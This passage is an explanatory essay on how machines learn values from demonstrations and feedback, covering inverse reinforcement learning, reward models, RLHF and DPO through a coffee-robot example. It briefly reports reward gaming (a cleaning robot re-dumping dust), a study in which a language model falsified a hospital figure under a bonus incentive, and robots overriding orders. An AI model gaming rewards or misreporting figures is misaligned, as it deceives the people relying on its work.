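# Learning AI values from demonstrations and feedback, and the prior attention that learning requires

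## What does it mean for a machine to learn values?

Value learning is the attempt to have a machine infer what people value from their behaviour, judgements or feedback, so that it can act accordingly. The idea comes from artificial intelligence research and now shapes the training of robots and of the language models behind chatbots. "Values" here includes both preferences, such as liking a clean kitchen, and moral convictions, such as the belief that nobody should scald a child. Most of the methods treat the two alike.

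In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Sotala (2016) divides the problem into learning human values and then acting in accordance with them. Sotala also argues that nobody proposing such systems had satisfactorily defined what the systems were supposed to learn. Engineers have mostly worked around that gap by using a number as a proxy for the value.

### Why designers stopped writing values down

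The number comes from a reward function, a rule that scores each situation or action. In reinforcement learning, a program tries things out and gradually shifts towards the behaviour that earns the highest total score. For a game, the designer can write a one-line rule that rewards winning and penalises losing. Outside games, simple rules go wrong in ways that are obvious only afterwards. *Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) repeats a standard example, a cleaning robot that earns reward for the dust it collects. The highest-scoring behaviour under that rule is to dump the dust out and sweep it up again.

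People can know what they want and still be unable to write it as a rule. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of highway driving. A driver keeps a safe distance, stays off the kerb and away from pedestrians, holds a reasonable speed, perhaps slightly prefers the middle lane, and trades all of these off without thinking about it. Abbeel and Ng could both drive, but did not believe they could state the exact trade-offs. They note that the goal might be as simple as "personal happiness" in English, but for a program it has to be written as a function of the situations met on the road. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, make a similar point about a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. The designer's rule has to take the robot's sensor readings as input,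 so it has to define "clean" in terms of those readings.

Others reached the same conclusion by considering machines much more capable than any robot of the time. Soares, in *The Value Learning Problem*, warns that a superintelligent machine would act as its makers programmed it, which may not match what they intended. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, thinks human values are probably too complex to program explicitly. The essay *What is ambitious value learning?* notes that small errors in a hand-written specification can have bad results, and suggests finding the specification with machine learning, which is good at using data to pick the right hypothesis from a vast number of candidates. *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (2023) extends the proposal to morality and suggests that AI systems could learn a culture's norms by observing its members, so nobody would have to handcraft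 a universal moral code.

The data come in two main forms, demonstrations and feedback. A demonstration is a recorded example of a person doing the task. A learner can copy the person's actions, or it can try to recover the reward function that would explain them, which is called inverse reinforcement learning. Copying is simpler, but it reproduces the person's mistakes and fails when circumstances change. On a highway, for example, the traffic is different every time, so retracing an expert's path doesn't work. A learner that recovers the reward function is trying to find out why the person acted that way, which requires an assumption about how people's actions relate to what they want.

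A preference comparison is a person's judgement that one of two behaviours or answers is better. Comparisons are useful because people can often recognise a good performance that they could not give themselves, for instance when a robot has many joints and a body nothing like a human one. Engineers train a reward model on many such comparisons until it scores behaviour roughly as people would. Language models get much of their training this way because, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the qualities of a good answer are hard to write as a single formula.

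Even when a machine learns from data, someone or something still has to determine which features it can learn about. A feature is a property of a situation that a learner can represent and give weight to. *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans* (2022) lists some that matter for a robot carrying a cup, such as its distance from a laptop and the angle at which it holds the cup. Any real room has far more properties, most of them irrelevant.

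Attention here means selecting which features to represent and learn from, not the component of the same name in the transformer networks inside language models. Radulescu, Niv and Ballard, in *Holistic Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate it with a newcomer to wine who finds that whites are refreshing in hot weather. She has drawn one useful distinction and ignored the winery, the grape and the colour of the label. If she drew too few distinctions, she would treat wines the same when they call for different choices, and if she drew too many, she would learn nothing that applied to the next bottle. Experiments suggest that people learn more readily about the features they attend to. Past rewards also change what people attend to.

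### The robot, the laptop and the sleeping child

Suppose a household robot has to carry coffee from the kitchen to its owner's desk. The owner demonstrates the task by carrying a mug there herself. The shortest route crosses the living room, past an open laptop and a sleeping child, but she takes a longer route that avoids both. What should the robot conclude from this?

The robot could conclude that hot drinks should stay away from electronics, or from children. Perhaps she was worried about waking the child, in which case the coffee is irrelevant and the robot should keep its noisy motors out of the room. She may care about both the laptop and the child, but not equally. She may also just like walking past the window. Her route fits all these explanations, and they lead to the same action on any morning exactly like this one, but not when the laptop is in a bag and the child is still on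 the sofa. A robot that has learned only about laptops will then take the short way and carry hot coffee past the child's head.

Roboticists study similar scenes. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a simulated arm carries coffee past a laptop and a person, with an apple and other clutter nearby. In the paper's example, a teacher guides the robot carefully around the laptop but pays little attention to how close it comes to the person. People cannot attend to everything at once, so their teaching covers some features well and others badly. The owner in the story may be thinking mostly about the child and still give a demonstration that seems to be about the laptop.

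The robot lacks her reasons. Sotala uses a legal example to show why reasons matter. American law once held that a landowner controlled all the space above the land, without limit. After the aeroplane was invented, a literal reading would have made every long flight a series of trespasses. Congress made the air a public highway, and in 1946 the Supreme Court upheld that decision. Sotala suggests that landowners gave up little they cared about. But nobody could have reached that judgement from a bare record of the old preference, without knowing what it was for. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) calls the general difficulty the "value generalization problem": people can communicate only some of what they value, and the machine has to infer the rest.

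### Four ways to miss the child

Suppose the robot carries the coffee past the child's head. Anyone who wants to repair the robot needs to know why, because at least four different faults could produce this behaviour.

A robot's sensors may not record a child on the sofa. If the robot navigates with a scanner at shin height, it detects the base of the sofa but nothing on top of it. More demonstrations will not help much, and the obvious remedy is a better sensor.

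The camera may also record the child, but the robot's representation may leave the child out. Bobu and colleagues distinguish the raw observations that sensors deliver from the representation, which is meant to keep only what matters for the task and is the reward function's only input. If the software reduces each image to a list of furniture and appliances, the list will include the sofa but not the child. The owner's detour is evidence about her values as they apply to the room she sees, but the robot treats it as evidence about the room in its representation, which contains a laptop and no child. It therefore attributes the whole detour to the laptop, and a hundred more detours past the same two obstacles would only reinforce the mistake.

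A third robot represents the child accurately but gives the child no weight. Even a sound learner can end up this way if the laptop and the child were both present at every demonstration and the laptop alone was enough to explain the route. Better evidence can correct the fault, such as a morning when the owner makes the same detour with the laptop gone.

The last fault is that a machine can judge correctly what it should do and then do something else. A robot might say that it should not carry hot coffee over a sleeping child, and then do it anyway. *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) shows this fault in language models. It gave models the same situation twice in separate sessions, once to judge from outside and once to act in. In one case, a hospital clerk called Dana has to report an average emergency-room wait of 38 minutes, but a figure below 30 would bring a bonus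 that saves her job. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model, consistently judged that Dana should enter the true figure, but when put in her place it entered 29 in 20 of 32 runs.

Part of that gap may come from the set-up, since the model could reason in writing before it judged but had to act by giving a single letter. When it reasoned about the stakes before acting, its choices came closer to its judgements. The pressure also mattered, since across all the scenarios the model went against its own judgement more often than in matched versions without the incentive. Several other models showed no detectable gap, so it is not a fixed property of language models. People show a gap too. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, compared the values that ten language models and 55 people reported with the values their choices expressed, and found a weak correlation in both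 groups, 0.3 for the models and 0.4 for the people.

These faults can be hard to tell apart. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave a small language model 400 patient cases, 144 of them hazardous, and its answers flagged only 65 of the hazards. Yet a simple classifier trained on the model's internal states could tell hazardous cases from harmless ones almost perfectly. Basu and colleagues describe this as a gap between knowledge and action, but it could equally be a case of missing weight. The classifier learned from doctors' labels, so its success shows that the information was present in the model, but not that the model had ever treated it as a sign of danger.

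### Three claims about bias

People arguing about whether value learning needs prior attention tend to conflate three claims: that learning needs some bias, that learning values needs a bias towards moral features in particular, and that somebody must build in this moral bias because the machine could not learn it.

An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner favour some generalisations over others that fit the data equally well. Mitchell (1980), in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*, gave the classic argument that a learner without one cannot generalise at all. *Evaluation and Selection of Biases* offers a toy problem that illustrates this, in which a learner has to find out which blocks stay put on a table. It can perceive their size, colour and shape, but isn't told that only shape matters. Suppose that each property has two values, which makes eight kinds of block, and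 that the learner has seen five of them. A learner with no bias rejects only the rules that contradict what it has seen. That leaves eight rules, one for each way of sorting the three unseen kinds into stable and unstable. For any unseen kind, four of these rules make it stable and four make it unstable, so the learner can do no better than chance. Seeing a sixth kind would show the learner whether that kind is stable, but tell it nothing about the other two.

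If the learner can consider only rules about shape, one block of each shape is enough for it to be right about all eight kinds, but if it can consider only rules about colour, it can never find the right answer. Attending to some features and ignoring others is therefore a bias, which can help the learner or make it fail depending on the problem.

Sterkenburg, in *Values in Machine Learning*, reports general agreement that even an idealised reasoner who updates beliefs by the rules of probability has no neutral starting point. However, *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) describes "soft" biases, which make a learner prefer some solutions but leave it able to represent almost any. A robot with a soft bias towards laptops could still learn about children, given enough evidence.

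Whether value learning needs a specifically moral bias is disputed. In favour of one, Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) observe in *Position* that a system has to determine which aspects of a situation are morally relevant before it can apply any moral norm, and that current approaches offer no general method for doing so. Some philosophers go further and hold that moral learning has to begin with a kind of moral attention. A general-purpose bias might be enough, however. A learner that looks for whatever best predicts its owner's detours could discover that children matter without any prior leaning towards moral features. Mitchell's argument doesn't settle the dispute, because it shows only that some bias is necessary, not which one. Sterkenburg criticises a similar inference in a related debate, where some philosophers argue that because learning algorithms need inductive assumptions,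 they must embody their designers' social and political values. Sterkenburg accepts that such values do enter the algorithms, but finds some of the arguments for this too hasty.

The claim that a learner needs "a bias towards moral features" has a weak and a strong reading. The weak reading, that the learner must be able to represent such features, is hard to deny. Utgoff and Mitchell (1982), in *Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning*, pointed out that a learner cannot acquire a concept that its language cannot describe. The strong reading, which is contested, is that the learner must favour moral features over features such as the colour of a sofa before it has seen any evidence that the moral ones matter.

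The claim that such a bias must be built in is disputed as well. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) argues that any bias a learner acquires depends on a further bias that neither experience nor evolution can supply. But that further bias could have no moral content, such as a preference for simple explanations, and the moral bias could be learned later. Utgoff and Mitchell themselves proposed a way for a program to extend its own language when the old one proved inadequate. *The Virtuous Machine* (2018) allows that what makes a situation stand out as morally important can be innate or learned. *Peter Railton on Moral Learning and Metaethics in AI Systems* (2020), a Future of Life Institute interview with the moral philosopher, describes people as developing their sensitivity to morally relevant information through experience from an early age.

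Whether a disposition counts as "built in" also depends on which stage of learning we are considering. If the coffee robot's makers install a language model that has already learned from a vast amount of human writing, the robot may arrive in the house disposed to notice sleeping children, even though its owner never taught it to and no engineer programmed it to.

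## How does a machine infer values from what people do?

Suppose a robot watches its owner walk around a laptop and a sleeping child. It can copy her path, or it can use inverse reinforcement learning to infer the reward function that explains her path and then plan its own route. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir) lists what the learner needs for this: a record of what the person did, some knowledge of what she could perceive, and a model of how the surroundings respond to actions.

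The extra work helps when the room changes, but only if the robot has inferred the right reward. If somebody pushes the sofa, with the child on it, across the owner's usual path, a robot that has learned to keep away from the child will find another way, while one that repeats the path will not. If only the laptop moves, the robot that repeats the path is still safe, but one that wrongly attributes the detour to the laptop is unsafe.

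Inferring values can also take far fewer examples than copying actions. Abbeel and Ng compared the two on a simulated grid of 128 by 128 squares, divided into 64 regions, a few of which carried hidden rewards. The copying program took the expert's action on any square where it had seen the expert, and moved at random elsewhere. The inferring program came close to the expert's performance after a few demonstrations, while the copying program needed many more. The inferring program had only 64 weights to learn, one for each region, whereas the copying program had to learn an action for each of 16,384 squares.

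### Matching feature totals

Abbeel and Ng assume that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features. For each feature, their method adds up how much of it the expert accumulates over a whole run, counting later moments slightly less. Because the reward is a weighted sum of the features, the score for the run is the same weighted sum of the totals. A robot whose totals equal the expert's therefore earns the same score as the expert, whatever the true weights are. The method looks for such behaviour as follows:

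1. Start with any behaviour and compute its feature totals.
2. Find the weights under which the expert outscores every behaviour found so far by the widest margin.
3. If that margin is tiny, stop.
4. Otherwise, use ordinary reinforcement learning to find the best behaviour under those weights, compute its totals, and go back to step 2.

Suppose that the short route across the living room, Route A, is 4 metres long and passes both the laptop and the child, while the owner's route, Route B, is 6 metres long and passes neither. The robot starts with Route A. The weights that most favour the owner's route over this one are proportional to the differences between them: 2 for length, −1 for passing the laptop and −1 for passing the child. The method's first estimate is therefore that she likes longer walks and dislikes passing the laptop and passing the child equally. Route B is best under those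 weights, so the robot takes it. Its totals for length and passes now match the owner's, and the search stops with the robot behaving correctly but using a reward function that is almost certainly wrong.

Abbeel and Ng's guarantee covers performance, and they say their method need not recover the expert's true reward. They tested it in a driving simulator with 15 features, demonstrating each of five driving styles for two minutes. The program imitated both a driver who avoided collisions and one who hit as many cars as possible. It gave collisions a negative weight for the careful driver and a positive one for the reckless driver. It could tell them apart because someone had included distance to the nearest car among the features.

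They also show that when the reward depends partly on something outside the list, the robot's performance falls short of the expert's by at most an amount proportional to the largest contribution that the features miss. This bound is small if the robot lacks a feature for the owner's slight preference for well-lit rooms, but it allows a very large loss if the robot lacks one for the child.

### Better options more often, but not always

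Feature matching does not determine a single reward function or a single behaviour. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal, and that many different behaviours can produce the same feature totals. Real demonstrations are also imperfect, so there may be no plausible reward function under which everything the person did was best.

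The usual remedy is to assume that people choose better options more often than worse ones, but not always. In the version that Ziebart and colleagues use, the probability of a path is proportional to the exponential of its reward. Two paths with equal rewards are therefore equally likely, and each extra point of reward multiplies a path's odds relative to another by about 2.7. Many versions multiply the reward by a number, often written β, which sets how reliable the learner expects the person to be. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always choosing the best option.

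Ziebart and colleagues applied the model to 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, using records of more than 100,000 miles of driving. They described each route by 22 totals, such as miles of interstate and number of hard left turns. On trips kept out of training, the model's most likely route shared 79% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72% for the fastest route. The model could represent the drivers' preferences only through those 22 totals. If a driver avoided a street because it felt unsafe at night, the model could at best have recorded a dislike of, say, narrow roads.

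The learner also has to assume what the person is choosing between. Suppose three equally good routes lead to the same place, and two of them begin with the same turning. If drivers choose between whole routes, each route has a one in three chance. If they choose one turning at a time, as Ramachandran and Amir assume, the route with its own first turning has a one in two chance and the others one in four each. The same record of trips can therefore imply different rewards, depending on which assumption the learner makes.

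Ramachandran and Amir combine noisy choice with Bayes' rule, which gives a probability for every candidate reward function R instead of picking one:

P(R | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | R) × P(R)

P(R) is the prior, the probability that the learner gives to R before it has seen any behaviour. P(behaviour | R) is the probability, under the noisy-choice assumption, that the person would act as she did if R were her reward function. The learner multiplies the two and rescales the results to sum to one, which gives its updated probability for each R. The designer can choose a prior to suit the task, for instance one that favours rewards near zero if most places probably don't matter. Ramachandran and Amir also prove that the learner loses the least reward on average by acting on the mean of the candidate reward functions, weighted by their probabilities.

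All of this depends on the noisy-choice assumption, which is only roughly true of people. An error in the amount of noise may do little harm. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, show that, in a simple series of separate choices, a robot that acts on the single most likely set of weights behaves the same even if it has the noise level wrong. The error stretches or shrinks all the weights together. (A robot that acts on the mean does not have this protection.)

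Misjudging the kind of mistake people make seems to be more serious. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a short-sighted person who heads for a small reward nearby because she does not look far enough ahead to see a large one. A learner that assumes ordinary noise will infer that she values the small reward nearly as much as the large one. In the paper's simulations, wrongly assuming ordinary noise damaged inference far more than the irrationality itself did. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) similarly conclude from a mathematical analysis that very mild errors in the assumed model of choice can produce very large errors in the inferred reward.

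### The two routes in numbers

To see what these methods can and can't extract from the owner's detour, suppose that every metre costs one point, passing near the laptop costs wL points and passing near the child costs wC points. Route A then scores −4 − wL − wC, and Route B scores −6. With β set to 1, the chance that the owner takes Route B is

P(B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(wL + wC − 2)))

where the 2 is the cost of the extra two metres. If she cares only about the laptop, with wL = 5 and wC = 0, the chance is 0.953. If she cares only about the child, with wL = 0 and wC = 5, it is also 0.953. The formula contains only the sum of the two weights, so mornings like this can reveal the sum but never how it divides. This is a small case of an ambiguity that theorists have proved much more generally.

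Now someone puts the laptop away, and Route A passes only the child.

| Weights learned (laptop, child) | Chance of B, both present | Chance of B, laptop gone | Best-scoring route, laptop gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 0 | 0.953 | 0.119 | A, past the child |
| 0, 5 | 0.953 | 0.953 | B |
| 2.5, 2.5 | 0.953 | 0.622 | B, by half a point |

The chances in the table are predictions about the owner. The robot itself takes whichever route scores best, so a robot that has learned the weights in the top row carries the coffee past the child every time.

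Suppose a Bayesian learner considers only the two extreme explanations, that the detours are entirely due to the laptop or entirely due to the child, and initially gives each a probability of one half. After a hundred detours past both, the probabilities haven't changed, because both explanations predicted every detour equally well. If the learner acts on the mean of the two explanations, it gives the laptop and the child a weight of 2.5 each, and it still goes round the child when the laptop disappears.

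However, this good result depends on the prior. If the learner had started by giving the child explanation a probability below 0.4, the mean penalty for passing the child would be under 2 points, which is less than the penalty for walking the extra two metres, so the robot would take the short way. More detours past both obstacles would never change this, but a single detour with the laptop gone would, because it is about eight times as likely under the child explanation as under the laptop explanation. If the two explanations start at one half each, one such detour raises the probability of the child explanation to 89%, and a second raises it to 98%.

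A robot can also avoid relying on the prior over weights. Zhou and Li (2024), in *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that a reward function can fit the demonstrations and still fail to capture the intended task. They keep a set of reward functions under which the expert does well, and train the robot to minimize its worst shortfall under any of them. With the laptop gone, Route B falls 2 points short if only the laptop mattered, and Route A falls 3 points short if only the child did. The robot would therefore take Route B, whichever explanation it had thought more likely. This works only if the set includes a reward function that takes the child into account.

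### A person who teaches

So far the owner has just been getting her coffee while the robot watched. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this is a poor way to teach. Someone who makes coffee efficiently never shows the robot where the spare beans are, or what to do if the pot is left on the heat. They also note that the robot should not adopt the person's reward function, because it would then want coffee for itself.

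"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" describes value learning as a game between a person and a robot, in which both receive the person's reward. She knows her reward function and the robot does not, but both know the possible reward functions and the initial probability of each. They observe each other's actions, and the robot updates its beliefs about her reward function as they play. Since the robot scores well only if she does, it has a reason to learn and she has a reason to teach, even when teaching lowers her immediate reward.

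In one example, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, while a robot watches. The robot can then make either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth 0.49 to her and a staple 0.51. If she ignored the robot, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would conclude that she prefers staples, probably by a wide margin, and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she instead makes one of each, her items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot, expecting her to teach, infers that she values the two about equally. It then makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

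Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a robot learning to move around a grid, with 500 randomly drawn reward functions. An expert demonstration went straight to the most rewarding spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. A teaching demonstration also visited the other good areas, and it gave better results on all their measures. The "person" in these tests was a program with built-in information about how the robot learned, and few owners have that information.

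The robot learned best when it expected the person to be fairly reliable but not perfect. With the two routes, for example, a perfect chooser takes Route B whenever the two penalties total more than 2, so the learner can't tell a total of 3 from a total of 300. If the person instead takes it on about 95 mornings in 100, the learner can work out that the total is about 5.

In the living room, she could teach the robot simply by putting the laptop in a drawer before walking the long way round. The robot could also ask which of the two she was avoiding. Its uncertainty about the weights gives it a reason to ask.

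### When the child is not on the list

Now suppose the owner cares only about the child, and the robot has features for length and the laptop but none for the child. On mornings when the child and the laptop are both present, she takes Route B about 95% of the time. The robot uses the same formula as before, but without wC, and wL = 5 fits her behaviour exactly.

If she still makes the detour after the laptop has gone, no value of wL can explain her choice, because neither route passes a laptop. A robot that keeps the penalty for length fixed must treat the detour as a mistake. If it can adjust that penalty too, it can instead infer that she doesn't mind the laptop and enjoys walking, at 1.5 points a metre. Route B then beats Route A by 3 points with or without the laptop, so its probability is again 0.953. This fits her choices perfectly, but the robot will now take the longest route it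 can find, even if that route passes people who are asleep.

The forum post *Data for IRL* has a similar example. A person walks to one corner to pick up a key and then to another to open a chest. If the data don't record whether she has the key, a standard learner infers that there is some reward along the way.

Uncertainty about the weights does not solve this problem. Bayes' rule multiplies each reward function's prior probability by how well it explains the behaviour. A reward function that is not among the candidates has a prior of zero, so its probability stays at zero. The cooperative game has the same limit, since it starts from a fixed set of possible reward functions. A robot can be very unsure how much its owner minds the laptop, ask her sensible questions about it, and still never consider the child. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations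 and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) points out that such methods infer which hypothesis is correct without checking whether any of them is.

Their own method has the robot estimate β along with the weights, and treat it as a measure of how well its features can explain the person's behavior. In one test, a robot arm moving a cup had features for efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. The researchers gave it a simulated demonstration that kept the cup away from a person's body, for which it had no feature. The robot ended up with its belief spread almost evenly over all the weights, and with the lowest values of β. A robot in that state can stop and ask for clarification, or leave its beliefs as they were. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020) uses the same signal to start learning a new feature.

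This is an improvement, but it works only when the listed features explain the person's behaviour badly. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a robot may explain behaviour fairly well with the features it has, even though the person cares about something else, and so mistake a missing feature for slight noise. While the laptop and the child are both in the living room, the robot can explain the person's behaviour perfectly, so its estimate of β doesn't reveal that a feature is missing.

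A designer could instead start the robot with a long list of features. Milli and colleagues tested this in simulations where a person gives orders and the robot may override them if it infers that she wants something else. A robot with irrelevant extra features still did better than one that always obeyed, but a robot that lacked relevant features overrode her too often and could do worse than the obedient one. They conclude that giving a robot too many features is far better than giving it too few.

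But their simulations drew each feature independently, so the robot could eventually tell the features apart. At home, the laptop and the child may be in the same room every morning, and a robot with both on its list still can't tell which one matters. Longer lists also require more data. On the grid, Abbeel and Ng's program needed fewer demonstrations when they specified in advance which regions carried rewards.

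### Learning values by name

Even when inverse reinforcement learning succeeds, it usually produces a single reward function, with no indication of which parts express safety, comfort or thrift. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the value systems of agents with preference-based and inverse reinforcement learning*, criticize cooperative inverse reinforcement learning in particular for this. They try to learn values explicitly, in two stages. The program first learns a separate reward function for each named value, representing what that value means in a given setting. It learns these functions from experts' ratings of how much better one course of action serves the value than another. It then infers from each person's choices how much weight that person gives to each value.

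For example, a driver chooses between two routes. The city route scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and the motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. If she gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability, the city route totals −5.6 and the motorway −5.4, so she takes the motorway. An observer who saw only this choice might think she cares more about fuel than time. The scores and weights show that time matters more to her, but that the motorway saves enough fuel to make up for the delay.

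Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on simulated people in two settings. In a road network based on Shanghai's, the program learned the meanings of sustainability, comfort and efficiency almost perfectly, unsurprisingly, since each corresponded directly to one of the features it received. In a burning building, the values were professionalism and "proximity" (saving as many lives as possible). The right score there depended on combinations of circumstances, such as how fierce the fire was and how well the firefighter knew the building, and the program's approximation was rougher.

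The method assumes that someone has already listed the relevant values and that everyone concerned roughly agrees on what each one means. The program also receives the features it uses to calculate those values. To teach the coffee robot this way, its owner would have to name the child's safety as a value before the first demonstration, and the robot would need some feature that registers the child.

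## How does a machine learn values from comparisons and rewards?

Suppose the owner gives the coffee robot its orders through a language model. She mentions that her child is asleep on the sofa and asks for a plan to get coffee to her desk. The model writes two answers. The first sends the robot straight across the living room. The second sends it round by the window, includes advice to keep hot coffee away from the child, and is longer and more polite. Someone whose job is to judge such answers picks the second.

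The record of this comparison contains the request, the two answers and the judge's choice, but not the reason for the choice. The judge may have been thinking of the child, or may just like long, courteous answers. Training has to use this record, along with thousands like it, to change how the language model behaves.

### From a choice to a score

A reward model reads a request and an answer and outputs a score, r. Engineers usually connect scores to choices with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. It gives the chance that a person prefers the detour to the direct plan as

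P(detour preferred) = exp(r_detour) / (exp(r_detour) + exp(r_direct))

If the detour scores 2 and the direct plan scores 1, the chance of choosing the detour is 73%. The robot applied the same noisy-choice rule to its owner's two routes. Only the difference between the scores matters, so scores of 101 and 100 also give 73%.

The training loss for a comparison is −log of the probability that the reward model gave to the judge's choice. If the detour scores 2 and the direct plan scores 1, the loss is 0.31 when the judge picks the detour and 1.31 when the judge picks the direct plan. Training adjusts the reward model to lower the total loss over all comparisons. A choice shifts the scores more when the model gave it a lower probability.

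If 73 judges in 100 prefer the detour, the loss is lowest when the gap between the scores is about 1. If all 100 prefer it, widening the gap always lowers the loss a little further. Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of responses were random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when the answer is obvious. The predicted chance that a judge prefers the detour then cannot exceed 95%, however wide the gap.

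The score doesn't show why 27 judges disagreed. They may have considered the child and thought the risk trivial, or they may have skimmed the request and missed the child. The formula treats both cases as noise, so the reward model doesn't learn to distinguish them.

### What people are judging when they compare

Christiano and colleagues used neural networks that could form their own features from the screen of a video game instead of relying on a designer's list. While the program practised, people compared pairs of clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and usually took three to five seconds to choose. A reward model kept learning from their choices, and the program kept training against the model's latest version. Between fifteen minutes and five hours of a non-expert's time was enough for most of the tasks, and about an hour was enough to teach a simulated robot to do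 a backflip.

With a network like this, a designer no longer has to put the child on a list. But the comparisons don't identify the feature that the judges had in mind, so the network may learn the wrong one.

The learner also needs an assumption about what people consider when they compare two clips. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people judge each clip by the total reward within it. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example where this seems wrong. One clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall but ends before the crash. In the other, a car avoids a crash but gets scraped. Only the second clip contains any damage, so the first has the higher total reward, yet most people would presumably prefer the second.

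Knox and colleagues propose that people instead judge how far each clip falls short of the best possible behaviour, which depends partly on the situation at the end of the clip. They collected people's preferences in a simple grid world and found that their assumption predicted those preferences better and led to better behaviour. The difference would also matter for the coffee robot, because people could mark down a two-second clip of it heading for the sofa with a full mug even though nobody has been burned yet.

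### Training an assistant

Comparisons became a standard way to train chatbots after OpenAI used them to turn GPT-3, a model that only continued text, into one that followed instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe three stages:

1. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to requests, and the model learned to imitate them. This stage used about 13,000 requests.
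2. For another 33,000 requests, contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 comparisons. The engineers trained a reward model on these, starting from a language model whose last layer they had replaced with one that outputs a single number.
3. The language model then answered 31,000 requests with no human labels. The reward model scored each answer, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring answers more likely.

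Contractors preferred the largest resulting model's answers to the original GPT-3's 85% of the time. They even preferred the answers of a version with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network).

The first two stages give the model different evidence, and neither includes the contractor's reasons. A demonstration shows a complete good answer, but not which parts of it matter or which changes would spoil it. A comparison shows that one answer is worse than another, though both may be bad.

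The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. To find out whether the reward model was just learning individual quirks, Ouyang and colleagues divided the contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four groups and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of contractors they had trained on with 72% accuracy, and the choices of contractors in the group left out with 70%. So they had learned something that the contractors shared. But OpenAI had screened the contractors and given them detailed instructions, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the result reflects the stated preferences of a specific group rather than human values in general.

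The instructions given to contractors affect how they rank answers. OpenAI asked contractors to put helpfulness first when they labeled the training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. A contractor could therefore rank the same two answers in opposite orders without any change in values. A reward model trained only on the rankings can't separate the contractor's values from the effect of the instructions.

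### Why the starting model still matters

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) show in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that if reinforcement learning maximized only the score, the ideal result would be a model that always gives the highest-scoring answer, or a few answers if they tie. This would happen even with a perfect reward model. An imperfect one adds a further danger, because its scores are reliable only for answers similar to those in its training data.

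Engineers therefore add a penalty for moving away from the base model, and train the language model to maximise

average reward − β × KL(π, π_base)

Here π(y) is the chance that the trained model gives answer y, and π_base(y) is the chance that the base model gives it. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y)/π_base(y)) over the trained model's answers. It is zero if the two models behave identically and grows as they diverge. β sets the strength of the penalty and is unrelated to the β that measured how reliably a person chooses.

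The model that does best on this objective is

π(y) ∝ π_base(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof by rewriting the objective as a constant minus β times the divergence between π and the model in this formula. That divergence is zero when the two are the same and positive otherwise, so no model can score higher than the one in the formula.

Suppose the base model recommends the direct plan 90% of the time and the detour 10% of the time, and the reward model gives them 0 and 1. With β = 0.5, the formula multiplies the direct plan's chance by exp(0) = 1 and the detour's by exp(2) ≈ 7.39. This gives 0.90 and 0.739, which rescale to about 0.55 and 0.45. After ideal training, the language model still recommends the direct plan more often than not, although the reward model prefers the detour. The result depends heavily on β:

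| β | Chance of direct plan | Chance of detour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| 0.1 | under 0.001 | over 0.999 |

The result also depends on the base model. If the base model had suggested the detour once in a thousand times, the trained model would suggest it about seven times in a thousand with β = 0.5. If the base model had never suggested it, the trained model wouldn't either. This kind of feedback reweights what the base model might already have said, so values it picked up in pretraining can survive. Actual training only approximates the formula, and may do worse with rare answers because it can reward an answer only if the model produces it.

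Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. The probabilities here are about which answer to give, whereas the Bayesian robot's were about what its owner wanted and so could give it a reason to ask her. A model that recommends the detour 45% of the time is not 45% sure that the owner would want it. Training treats a single set of scores as correct, and the model's answers vary because of the base model and the penalty.

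### Doing without the reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to pursue the same objective without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. They turned the formula around, so that it gives the reward in terms of the trained model:

r(y) = β × log(π(y)/π_base(y)) + c

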